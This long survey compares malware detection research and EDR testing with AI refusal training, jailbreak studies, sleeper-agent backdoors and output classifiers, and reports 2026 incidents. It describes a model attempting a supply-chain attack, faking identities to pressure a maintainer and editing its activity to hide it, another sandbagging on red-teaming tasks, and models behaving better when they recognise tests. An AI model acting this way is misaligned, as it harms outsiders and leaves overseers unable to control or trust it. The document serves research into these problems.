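*AccessMiner*, a 2010 paper by Lanzi, Balzarotti and colleagues, described a larger test, using 1.5 billion system calls recorded from 242 programs on ten computers in normal use. The researchers built a common type of detector, which looks for short sequences of calls that occur in malware and in none of the harmless programs used for training. A program that makes calls number 12, 3, 17, 9 and 11, for example, contains the three-call sequences 12-3-17, 3-17-9 and 17-9-11. At its most sensitive settings, the detector caught most malware but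 also flagged almost 40% of the harmless programs. Less sensitive settings reduced both the false alarms and the detection rate.

The trouble was that harmless programs vary so much. All but two of the 242 produced sequences that appeared in no other program, so an unfamiliar sequence usually meant only that someone had installed new software or used an old program in a new way.

Lanzi and colleagues then looked at where programs read and write. Ordinary programs mostly write to their own folders and to temporary ones, while malware often alters other programs or the system's settings. A model of these habits that considered only attempts to write files caught about 90% of active malware and wrongly flagged about 4% of harmless programs. They traced the false alarms to software updates and their own recording tool, and added rules to permit both. With these rules and a similar model for the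 registry, where Windows stores its settings, they detected 91% of the malware with no false alarms.

That zero is optimistic, because the researchers adjusted the rules after seeing which harmless programs the detector had flagged. They also removed about 3,000 of their 10,838 malware samples, which had neither written anything nor opened a network connection. Many had quit or crashed early. It is hard to call these samples malicious from what they did, but a program can also stay inactive until certain conditions occur. A program that only sends spam over the network and leaves the rest of the computer alone would escape this detector.

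Canali, Lanzi and colleagues (2012), in *A Quantitative Study of Accuracy in System Call-Based Malware Detection*, compared 215 ways of describing behaviour. They trained their detectors on 6,000 malware samples and on records from nine users' computers, then tested them on 1,200 other malware samples and a tenth computer. They did this ten times, testing on a different computer each time. One detector looked for sequences of four system calls together with their arguments, such as the name of the file to open. At its most sensitive setting, it caught 98% of the malware but also flagged almost 45% of the harmless programs. Getting the false-positive rate close to zero cut detection to 35%.

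The best detector caught 99% of malware with a false-positive rate of 0.4%. It grouped low-level calls into actions such as "read a file", kept the arguments, and looked for pairs of actions in a certain order. The two actions didn't have to be adjacent, so malware couldn't break the match by inserting irrelevant calls between them. The arguments were essential because almost every program reads files, and the arguments show which ones. On a computer with 242 programs, a rate of 0.4% would produce about one false alarm, compared with about 109 for the detector that flagged 45%.

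The rate of false alarms also depends on the user. *Behavioural Detection and Prevention of Malware on OS X* (2016) reports a detector for Apple computers that caught all the malware in its test, with a false-positive rate that ranged from 0% to 20% across three types of user. The detector watched for programs that start command-line tools, and some people use many such programs in their ordinary work.

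None of this guarantees that a detector will recognise new behaviour. *Effective and Efficient Malware Detection at the End Host* (Kolbitsch, Milani Comparetti and colleagues, 2009) described malware by the way data passes from one system call to another. The detector could ignore the order of unrelated calls, so shuffling them did not prevent detection. The researchers built these descriptions from six malware families and tested them on 263 other samples from the same families. The detector caught 64% of the samples overall, with 92% caught among variants used in training but only 23% among new variants.

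The detector raised no false alarms in that study, but the main test used only five ordinary applications. When the researchers turned off the more complex data-flow checks, all five triggered false alarms. The checks also took time. The detector slowed a file-compression benchmark by 2.4% and compiling a program by 39.8%.

### Today's products for businesses

Companies now sell behavioural detection to businesses as endpoint detection and response (EDR). Software on each endpoint (a computer or other device on the customer's network) records events such as new processes, changed files and network connections, and sends them to a central system that looks for links between them. For example, a document that starts a command-line tool may be harmless, but the event is much more suspicious if the tool then downloads a program that reads stored passwords. Security staff can use the records to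 trace an attack, and can stop a process or disconnect a computer.

The American nonprofit MITRE tests these products by imitating the methods of real attackers step by step. CyberScoop's *Latest round of MITRE ATT&CK evaluations put cybersecurity products through rigors* reports on the 2024 round, which tested products from 19 companies against two kinds of ransomware and North Korean malware for Apple computers. William Booth, who runs the evaluations, said that some products detected 100% of the malicious activity but had a false-positive rate of 90%. Ransomware was especially difficult because it can look like ordinary file encryption.

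Palo Alto Networks, one of the participating companies, reports in *MITRE ATT&CK 2024* (2024) that MITRE included 20 harmless activities in the detection phase and 30 in the protection phase. These numbers are too small to estimate how many false alarms a product would raise on an ordinary day. Still, a product that flags nearly everything has not distinguished attacks from normal work, even if it has detected every attack.

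In the 2025 round, MITRE put more emphasis on blocking attacks and on producing fewer, more useful alerts. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* describes large differences between the 11 participants. Products from CrowdStrike, Cybereason and ESET raised a handful of alerts for each attack, while those from Sophos and Trend Micro raised hundreds, many of them of low or medium importance. Three companies' products blocked some of the activity in a test where all of it was harmless. MITRE dropped a test of tampering with the systems that manage logins because it was too hard to distinguish the attack from legitimate administration.

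SecurityWeek reports that Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and SentinelOne did not take part in 2025, citing the resources required. Their absence makes the two years difficult to compare. SecurityWeek also quotes a warning that companies claiming a score of 100% may have chosen flattering results or used settings that no real customer would want.

Products do much better against ordinary malware. AAP's *Independent Testing Shows Which Business Security Products Actually Hold Up* reports that AV-Comparatives tested 16 business products on 400 real-world cases from March to June 2026. Kaspersky, Bitdefender and Elastic each stopped 99.8%, missing about one case. Approval also required no false alarms on common business software, and J-Stories' *Independent testing shows which business security products actually hold up* reports that 15 of the 16 products met all the requirements.

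These products used current signatures, cloud servers and behavioural detection together, so the 99.8% does not measure behavioural detection alone and cannot be compared with the figures from 2012. It does show that antivirus software recovered from the state that led Symantec's Brian Dye to call it dead in 2014. MITRE's results are worse largely because its testers imitate intruders who use administrators' own tools, which may leave no malicious file to find and very little unusual behaviour.

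Malware that stays idle while someone is watching also remains a problem. Kolbitsch and colleagues call this the fundamental limitation of all methods that analyse malware by running it. The malware must eventually act on a victim's machine, which gives a detector there another chance to catch it, but the detector has to react before the damage is done.

### The CrowdStrike outage

Attackers change their methods, so behavioural detectors need frequent updates too. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent new detection rules to Windows computers running its EDR software, Falcon. One rule used a 21st input value, but the software supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the missing value, it read memory it should not have. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where such an error crashes the whole computer.

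CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million Windows computers had crashed by then. That was less than 1% of all Windows computers, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over the following days. Many of the computers crashed again each time they restarted, so staff had to repair them one at a time.

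CrowdStrike released new versions of the Falcon software in stages, but it sent rule updates to all customers at once so that protection would reach them quickly. If it had first sent the faulty update to 1% of the affected computers and waited for problems, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The other 99% would have gone without the new rules during the wait, which is a serious drawback when an attack is spreading. An error in CrowdStrike's checking software had let the faulty rule through, so the quick automatic check did not remove the need to try the update on a few machines. The company has since introduced staged releases for its rules.

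### Changing the machine instead of the scanner

Operating-system companies can also remove features that malware depends on. For example, the Windows feature AutoRun could start a program automatically when a user inserted a disk or USB stick. Worms such as Conficker copied themselves to USB sticks and used AutoRun to start on the next computer. In February 2011 Microsoft sent an update to Windows XP and Vista that turned AutoRun off for USB sticks, as it already was in Windows 7.

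Microsoft found that by May 2011, infections with malware that abused AutoRun had fallen by 59% on Windows XP and 74% on Vista compared with 2010. This was a comparison over time, not an experiment, so other causes may have contributed. Disabling AutoRun for USB sticks worked against any malware that relied on it to spread from them, including malware not yet written, and no one had to identify the malware first. Malware could still spread from USB sticks in other ways. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, used a flaw in how Windows displayed shortcut icons.

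Attackers also often used macros, small programs inside Office documents. For years Office displayed a warning above such documents, and attackers persuaded people to click the button that let the macro run. In 2022 Microsoft began blocking macros by default in files from the internet and removed that button. The security company Proofpoint found that attackers' use of macro-enabled attachments fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. Much of that fall came before the block had reached most users, so attackers were probably reacting to Microsoft's announcement as well as to the block.

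Attackers moved quickly to other formats. Over the same period, Proofpoint counted a nearly 175% increase in the use of container files, such as disk images and archives, and Windows shortcut files. By early 2023 many attackers were hiding malware in documents for OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking program, until Microsoft restricted those too. Others began showing people a fake error message and asking them to "fix" it by running a command. ESET's detections of this trick rose by more than 500% from the second half of 2024 to the first half of 2025. The change to macros closed one route almost completely, and several of the routes attackers found to replace it depended more on fooling the user.

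Code signing lets an operating system check who published a program. The publisher adds a digital signature that only the holder of a secret key can make, and the system can refuse or warn about programs without a valid one. These signatures are unrelated to the virus signatures used by a scanner. An attacker who steals a key can defeat the check. Stuxnet carried valid signatures made with keys from two Taiwanese hardware companies. *Certified Malware* (Kim, Kwon and Dumitraș, 2017) examined 325 signed malware samples and found valid signatures on 189 of them.

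An allowlist is stricter, because it permits only programs that an administrator has approved. It blocks new malware without anyone having to recognise it. The Australian government's cybersecurity agency estimated that allowlisting, together with prompt updates and tighter control of administrator accounts, would have prevented at least 85% of the targeted intrusions it dealt with. That figure covers all three measures together, so the effect of allowlisting alone is unknown. Administrators must also keep the list up to date, which is easier for a cash register than for a programmer's laptop.

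Attackers can still misuse the programs on the list. Windows includes powerful tools for administrators, and an intruder with a stolen password can use them without installing anything. CrowdStrike classified 79% of the attacks it detected in 2024 as free of malware, up from 40% in 2019. AV-Comparatives' *Advanced Threat Protection (ATP) Test 2025* (2025) therefore includes "fileless" attacks, which leave no ordinary program file for a scanner to examine.

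Phones combine several of these protections. Each app runs in a sandbox, which keeps it away from other apps' data unless the user or the system grants access. Apple and Google also review the apps in their stores. Google found harmful apps on 0.08% of the Android devices that installed apps only from its Play store in 2018, and on 0.68% of those that also installed apps from elsewhere. Both groups had the sandbox, so the difference reflects the store's checks and the users' habits. Criminals have responded by persuading users to grant their apps extra permissions, while government spyware makers look for flaws in the sandbox.

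### Malware that uses AI to rewrite itself

In November 2025 Google's threat intelligence group described PROMPTFLUX, a program that used Google's Gemini model to rewrite its code so that antivirus software would not recognise it. It was still experimental and, in the form Google examined, could not break into a computer. The same report covered PROMPTSTEAL, which Russian state hackers had used in Ukraine. It used a language model to write its commands while it was running, instead of containing them all in advance. In February 2026 Google described HONESTCUE, which obtained the code for its next stage from Gemini and ran it without saving it to disk.

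People with little skill can also use AI to write malware. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used its model Claude to develop ransomware that included methods of avoiding detection, and had sold it for $400 to $1,200. The criminal appeared unable to build the difficult parts without Claude's help.

Attackers have long changed the form of their code, and they could already make a new file for every victim without AI. Ransomware rewritten by a language model must still encrypt files, so a behavioural detector has the same chance of noticing it. If malware contacts a commercial model while running, the model's provider can cut off its access and security staff can look for the connection. An attacker can avoid both problems by generating the variants beforehand or using a model on a private computer.

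A change in the way malware achieves its purpose would be more serious. Kolbitsch and colleagues argued in 2009 that their detector made things hard for malware authors, because redesigning a program's behaviour took a lot of manual work and was difficult to automate. Language models can now do much of that work. The detector's 64% success rate came from a test in which more than half of the samples belonged to known variants. If every sample had been a new variant, the rate would have been closer to 23%. Modern products have far more data and faster updates than that prototype, but they also rely on attackers reusing methods someone has already observed.

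## Training models to decline, 2022 to 2026

AI developers train the model they want to keep safe, whereas antivirus companies cannot change the malware they scan for. Since 2022, developers have used this advantage to teach models to decline harmful requests. Models learned to decline requests like those in their training quite reliably, but it was much harder to extend this behavior to unfamiliar requests and, later, to long tasks that a model carries out alone.

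### How refusal training works

After pretraining, its first round of training, a model may answer a question about making poison as readily as one about baking bread. The usual way to change this comes from *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), in which Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3.

People first write good answers to a set of prompts, and the developer trains the model to imitate them. To teach refusal, the developer includes harmful requests with answers that decline them. The model then writes several answers to each of many new prompts, and people rank the answers. The developer uses the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score. If answers A and B have the scores r_A and r_B, the estimated chance that a person would prefer A is

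P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

where σ is the same function as in the linear probe. Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until these estimates fit people's actual choices as well as possible.

The last stage is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. The model answers more prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm changes the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point, because without it the model can drift towards strange text that scores well. If people consistently ranked refusals above harmful answers, the model learns to refuse.

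Human rankings are slow and expensive to collect, and the people who make them have to read harmful answers. In December 2022 Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic described Constitutional AI, in which a model does much of this work. The model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a short list of written principles. A model also picks the less harmful of two answers, and these choices replace the human rankings for harmlessness.

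### What developers expected

People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. InstructGPT also followed instructions in other languages and about computer code, though both were rare in its training data. This gave reason to hope that training a model to decline harmful requests would carry over just as well. But Ouyang and colleagues also found that InstructGPT wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 when explicitly asked to, because it had become better at following instructions.

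In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor to answer requests for forbidden content. It acknowledged that jailbreaks still worked and recommended monitoring as well.

Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt offered two explanations for those jailbreaks in *Jailbroken* (2023). One is that developers train a model towards several goals, such as following instructions and avoiding harm, and a prompt can bring these goals into conflict. The other is that pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can answer a request written in a form that its safety training never included. Their attacks succeeded on over 96% of the prompts they tried against leading models of the time. They argued that making models larger would not solve the problem, since a larger model can process requests in even more forms.

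The second explanation resembles the problem with virus signatures, which also detected little beyond known examples. In 2024 Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion found that one simple kind of rewording, tried up to 20 times for each request, raised the share of harmful requests that GPT-4o answered from 1% to 88%. Adding examples of this rewording to a model's training data largely removed the weakness. The fix was easy once someone had found the weakness, but it didn't address others. Refusal training alone still gave weak protection in early 2025, when 86% of the jailbreak attempts in an Anthropic test succeeded against a model without classifiers.

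### Refusals a few words deep

Two studies from 2024 looked for the reason inside the models. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues compared models' token-by-token predictions on harmful answers before and after safety training. The training had greatly changed the predictions for the first few tokens but barely changed the later ones. About 96% of the refusals by one version of Meta's Llama 2 began with one of a few stock phrases. Even a model without safety training would usually go on to refuse if its answer already began with such a phrase. Safety training had therefore mainly taught the models how to begin an answer, and it did little to stop a harmful answer once it was under way.

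Qi and colleagues then trained a model on answers that start with harmful content but turn into a refusal. The success rate of attacks that exploited the weakness fell from about 50% to less than 5%. An automated attack of a different kind still worked on nearly a fifth of requests.

The other study, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, by Andy Arditi, Oscar Obeso and colleagues, examined 13 open-weight chat models. A model's activations at any moment can be represented as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In each model, refusal largely depended on one direction in that space. When the researchers suppressed it, the model mostly stopped refusing, and when they added it, the model refused harmless requests. Information about chemistry is spread widely through a model's weights, but the tendency to refuse chemistry questions was a narrow, separate feature.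 This helps explain why people can remove refusals from open-weight models without making them much less capable.

In 2025, Tom Wollschläger and colleagues complicated this account by showing that several independent directions can control refusal in the same model. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), Jiachen Zhao and colleagues found that a model's internal estimate of whether a request is harmful is distinct from its tendency to refuse. Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal but left the estimate almost unchanged, so the model answered requests that its activations still marked as harmful. Linear probes can read this estimate directly, so they could still flag such requests. These failures came less from the model's recognition of harm than from the link between that recognition and its behaviour.

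Other researchers tried training models against harmful internal states instead of harmful openings, and reported that attacks almost never succeeded. Nathaniel Li and colleagues then had people attack several such defences in ordinary multi-turn conversations. The testers succeeded over 70% of the time against defences that had held automated attacks to single-digit success rates. As with antivirus software, tests against existing attacks overstated the protection against people who could adapt.

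### Teaching the reasons as well as the rules

Ordinary refusal training shows a model examples of good behaviour and leaves it to infer the rules. *Deliberative Alignment*, by Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI (2024), describes a way to teach the rules directly to reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. The model first receives each training prompt with the relevant part of OpenAI's safety policy, and writes a chain of thought that applies the policy, followed by an answer. A second model, which also has the policy, discards the poor examples. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompts and trains the model on the remaining examples, so that it learns to recall the policy and reason from it. The reward model also has access to the policy during the reinforcement learning that follows.

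OpenAI published figures comparing o1-preview, an early reasoning model, with GPT-4o, which answered without a chain of thought. On difficult harmful prompts, including jailbreaks, GPT-4o gave safe answers 71% of the time and o1-preview 93%. On a public benchmark that scores each model against the most effective tenth of jailbreaks for each prompt, GPT-4o scored 0.22 out of 1 and o1-preview 0.84. o1-preview also answered slightly more of the harmless requests that look dangerous, so the improvement did not come just from refusing more. The two models differed in other ways, and some of the gain may have come from reasoning in general.

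A model that can only comply or refuse has a poor choice when a request has both innocent and dangerous uses. In August 2025, with GPT-5, OpenAI introduced safe completions, a method that judges the answer instead of the request. The reward is, in essence, a product:

reward = helpfulness × safety

One alternative to refusal training sets the reward by multiplying a rating for helpfulness by a rating for safety. If both ratings run from 0 to 1, a complete answer with dangerous details might score 1 × 0 = 0, a bare refusal 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and a general explanation without those details 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so training favours the general explanation. In OpenAI's comparison of the two methods, models trained this way were safer on dual-use requests, made less serious mistakes when they failed, and gave more useful answers. Because the reward depends on what the answer contains, disguising a request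 should also help an attacker less, and the model in effect learns to apply the same test as an external output filter.

On 22 January 2026 Anthropic moved further from rules by replacing its list of principles with a long document, also called a constitution, that explains why its model Claude should act in certain ways. (The constitutions behind Anthropic's classifiers are separate documents.) Anthropic argues that a model that learns always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this does not serve the person, might generalise from this and behave as if protecting itself mattered more than the people it talks to. The constitution keeps firm rules for a few extreme cases, such as weapons that could kill large numbers of people. Elsewhere Claude is meant to use judgement, giving priority to not undermining human oversight when aims conflict. Anthropic published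 no experiment alongside the constitution that separated its effect from that of the rest of Claude's training, so nobody outside the company can say how much the explanations help.

### When the task is legitimate and the method is not

All these methods were designed mainly for cases where a person asks for something harmful. An agent, a model that works through a long task with tools such as a web browser, can also choose a harmful way to complete a legitimate task, so there may be no harmful request to refuse.

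In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave seven models an exercise to find protected data in a simulated computer network. AISI had deliberately left the internet connected and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, so only the models' own dispositions could keep them from acting on other people's computers. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, or about one in five, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also reports. The tenth was one of 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

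The most serious case was an attempted supply-chain attack, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people use. Mythos 5 submitted such code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

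AISI's mistakes contributed to the incident. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the exercise look impossible to solve by permitted means, though Mythos 5 also broke the rules in runs where it had the instructions it needed. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this incident and some similar ones to poor operational security and two faults in the models: a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task, and "motivated reasoning", or reaching whatever conclusion lets the task continue.

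Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as simulated characters, which would be less worrying if it sincerely believed this. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They took the summary of earlier work from which the model had continued its task, added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person uninvolved in the exercise, and let the model continue in a simulation. With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. Yet it continued the attack, or preparations for it, in every run, even with all 16. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

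The model's arguments that the maintainer was simulated were often bad. 17% of its answers contained the argument that a responsible exercise would never involve attacking a stranger, so this stranger had to be part of the exercise. This assumes that the attack was part of the exercise, which is the point in question. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that allowed the attack. They suspect that training had rewarded models for finishing tasks and so favoured convenient conclusions, but they could not examine the training.

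To find out how common the behaviour was, they ran eight models through 100 invented scenarios, again in simulation and without classifiers. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason it gave when it did not.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
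| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | forbidden or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | forbidden or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | forbidden or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | forbidden or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | forbidden or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |

A low rate is not always evidence of a good disposition. GPT-5.5 never reached the last stage of an attack, but mostly because it was blocked, and a more capable model with the same disposition might have succeeded. The rate for Opus 4.8 is probably too low, since it ran out of working memory in 153 of its 200 runs.

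In an earlier report on the same scenarios, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of clearer instructions in the ten scenarios that had provoked the most misbehaviour. When they added the line "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope", attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. It always received the same automatic reply, telling it to use its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as approval.

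OpenAI describes Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of 54,218 tasks from the company's internal use of its coding agent, Astra drew 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol drew 73, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. But Astra behaved worse than Sol in AISI's scenarios. Both results can be correct, because OpenAI simulated everyday work while AISI simulated hard exercises in which earlier attempts had failed, and a model can improve on average while getting worse under pressure. The average still matters, because at Astra's rate of one serious flag in about 1,600 tasks, a company that ran a million tasks a day would see more than 600 flags daily.

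Souly and colleagues think Astra's classifiers would probably have blocked much of this behaviour if they had been turned on. The tests measured only the trained-in disposition, so they are very useful for judging it but overstate the danger from the products that customers use.

### Why a disposition is hard to verify

A developer can test an output filter on a large collection of stored text and expect it to treat similar text the same way in use. But a model's trained disposition to decline can be observed only in how the model acts in particular situations, and no test can cover all the situations an agent will meet.

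Opus 5.5 made no attempt to deliver malicious code in 300 runs, but this result cannot exclude a true rate just under 1%. If the true rate were 1%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no attempts in 300 independent runs (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). The real uncertainty is larger because Järviniemi and colleagues ran each of the 100 scenarios three times, so the runs were not fully independent.

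A more awkward problem is that a model may behave well because it recognises the test. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in them, but misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real. Its measured rate would be

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10% = 1%

and its rate in real use could be ten times as high. Mythos 5 mentioned the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs. The newer Anthropic models, which did so much better, mentioned it far more often. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or this awareness explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Järviniemi and colleagues consider the question open.

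Earlier research gives some reason for suspicion. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that deliberative alignment had reduced the o3 model's covert rule-breaking from 13% to 0.4% in their tests. But the trained model also recognised tests more often, and the researchers found that this recognition itself lowered the rate, so only part of the improvement was certain to carry over to real use.

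Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse than it would in real use. Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that its tools were returning invented results, and it might have been more careful on the real internet. But the models in the real incidents also described real targets as simulated, so Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers take bad behaviour seriously even when the model says it is in a simulation.

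Neither asking a model about its values nor reading its chain of thought is a substitute for watching what it does. Mythos 5 gave the right answer about the maintainer and attacked anyway. In one of four other incidents that Anthropic investigated, the company's monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified. OpenAI has also concluded that auditors need methods beyond the chain of thought. Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* that Astra quietly underperformed on safety research tasks, such as red-teaming, and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it.

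The incidents are hard to find even afterwards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of about 141,000 test transcripts found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems. The search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth case, from January 2026. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

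Training can also hide a bad disposition without removing it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Training against examples of misbehaviour sometimes taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely, so they looked safe in every test that lacked it. The experiment shows that a model can pass the usual tests and still have such a disposition, but it does not show that ordinary training produces one, because the researchers planted this one deliberately.

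Developers must argue from several kinds of incomplete evidence. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) combines experience with earlier models, tests of the current ones, limits on what the models can do covertly, and monitoring. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise evaluations more often than Anthropic believes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed part of the report for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low. Their main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough, and they gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. If limited capability is what keeps the risk low, that protection will weaken as the models improve. They judged the report's evidence far too weak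 to rule out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. They called their own review relatively lightweight, as they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not test the models' dispositions themselves.

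## Output classifiers for language models, 2022 to 2026

Output classifiers are easier to test than a model's disposition, and a developer can replace one without retraining the model. The earliest classifiers were easy to fool, but from 2025 developers built much better ones out of language models. These stop most of the jailbreaks people have tried on them, and they have become far cheaper to run. How long they delay a skilled attacker is less certain, partly because testers have found so few successful attacks that chance has a large effect on the figures.

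### Word lists and moderation models

The simplest filter looks for words on a list. It is fast, and anyone can see why it blocked something, but a single word rarely shows whether a text is harmful. A list that includes "kill" blocks a programmer who wants to kill a frozen process and lets through a murder plan that avoids the listed words. Users can also misspell a word on purpose, much as virus writers changed a few bytes to get past a signature.

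Moderation models learn from labelled examples, so they can take a word's context into account. In August 2022 Todor Markov and colleagues at OpenAI described the model behind the company's moderation service, which scores text for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm. In December 2023 Hakan Inan and colleagues at Meta released Llama Guard, a language model with 7 billion parameters that classifies users' messages and a model's answers. A developer lists the forbidden categories in its prompt and can change them without retraining Llama Guard.

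These tools helped keep offensive text out of ordinary products. Someone who wants help with a weapon and will spend days disguising the request is much harder to stop.

### Written rules and artificial examples

In January 2025 Sharma and colleagues described Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic built to defend against opponents of that kind. They had first tried training the model itself on successful attacks, but the improvement did not carry over well between settings, for example from ordinary text to code.

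They concentrated on universal jailbreaks, single strategies that work on most harmful requests in a domain. Making a chemical weapon takes many steps, and a person without training cannot tell which answers are wrong, so one lucky answer is of little use. Suppose a process has ten steps, and a jailbreak has a 60% chance of producing a detailed answer for each. The chance of getting all ten is

0.6^10 ≈ 0.006

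or about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues made a similar calculation, and took the 60% from their most successful tester, who got detailed answers to six questions out of ten. They call it illustrative, because real steps are neither independent nor equally hard. An attacker may also find some of the missing steps in a library.

The classifiers learn from artificial examples written by language models. A helpful-only model writes requests for every category in the constitution, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Other steps translate and paraphrase the examples and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. Another model generates new attacks from descriptions of known techniques. Anthropic also adds harmless requests written by contractors, to keep the classifiers from refusing too much. To cover a new danger, the developer can edit the constitution and generate new examples without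 waiting for an attack.

The output classifier has to estimate at every token whether the complete answer will be harmful, but each training example has only one label for the whole text. Sharma and colleagues began by penalising the classifier at every token for the difference between its estimate and that label. Over the first three quarters of training, they gradually replaced each token's estimate in this calculation with the highest estimate up to that point. This matches how the system works in use, where a single score above the threshold ends the answer.

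The output classifier was meant to stop most jailbreaks by itself. The input classifier supported it by blocking prompts designed to disguise the answer, for example by setting up a code.

### The first tests and the public challenge

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. They spent an estimated 4,700 hours trying to make the model answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a strategy that worked on all ten. None of the participants' 113 reports described such a strategy, even though an answer counted if it had only half the detail of an unrestricted model's answer. Nine reports described successful attacks on more than six questions.

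Even these scores somewhat overstate the danger, because many of the best reports exploited the grading more than the classifiers. Some testers reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others obtained very long answers that earned points for their length. But the prototype was also unusable as a product, because it refused about 44% of the traffic to Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

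For the next version, Anthropic lengthened the list of permitted subjects, adjusted the thresholds and used a smaller language model. Anthropic then tested it with 10,000 artificial jailbreak prompts about chemical weapons, some using techniques kept out of the training data. The classifiers reduced the share of attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the share of refused conversations by 0.38 percentage points. That is about 19 more refusals in a random sample of 5,000 conversations, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

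An ordinary language model instructed to act as a classifier missed more attacks, refused more harmless conversations and cost more than the trained classifiers. Larger classifiers, more training examples and more varied disguises in those examples all improved detection.

Sharma and colleagues also separated the contributions of training and filtering, using a tenth of the prompts that the human testers wrote. A helpful-only model gave a harmful answer to about 16% of them. The figure was probably this low because the testers had altered many questions too much. Trained refusals reduced it to about 14%, an input classifier to 2%, and both classifiers to 0.5%. The refusals removed about an eighth of the successful attacks, and the classifiers removed nearly all the rest. This is strong evidence that the classifiers provided most of the protection in that system, though the model was Claude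 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024, and refusal training has improved since.

In February 2025 Anthropic opened a version of the system to the public for a week and challenged people to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 people who got past at least one question spent roughly 3,700 hours on the challenge. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants or teams did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline, and paid the four a total of $55,000.

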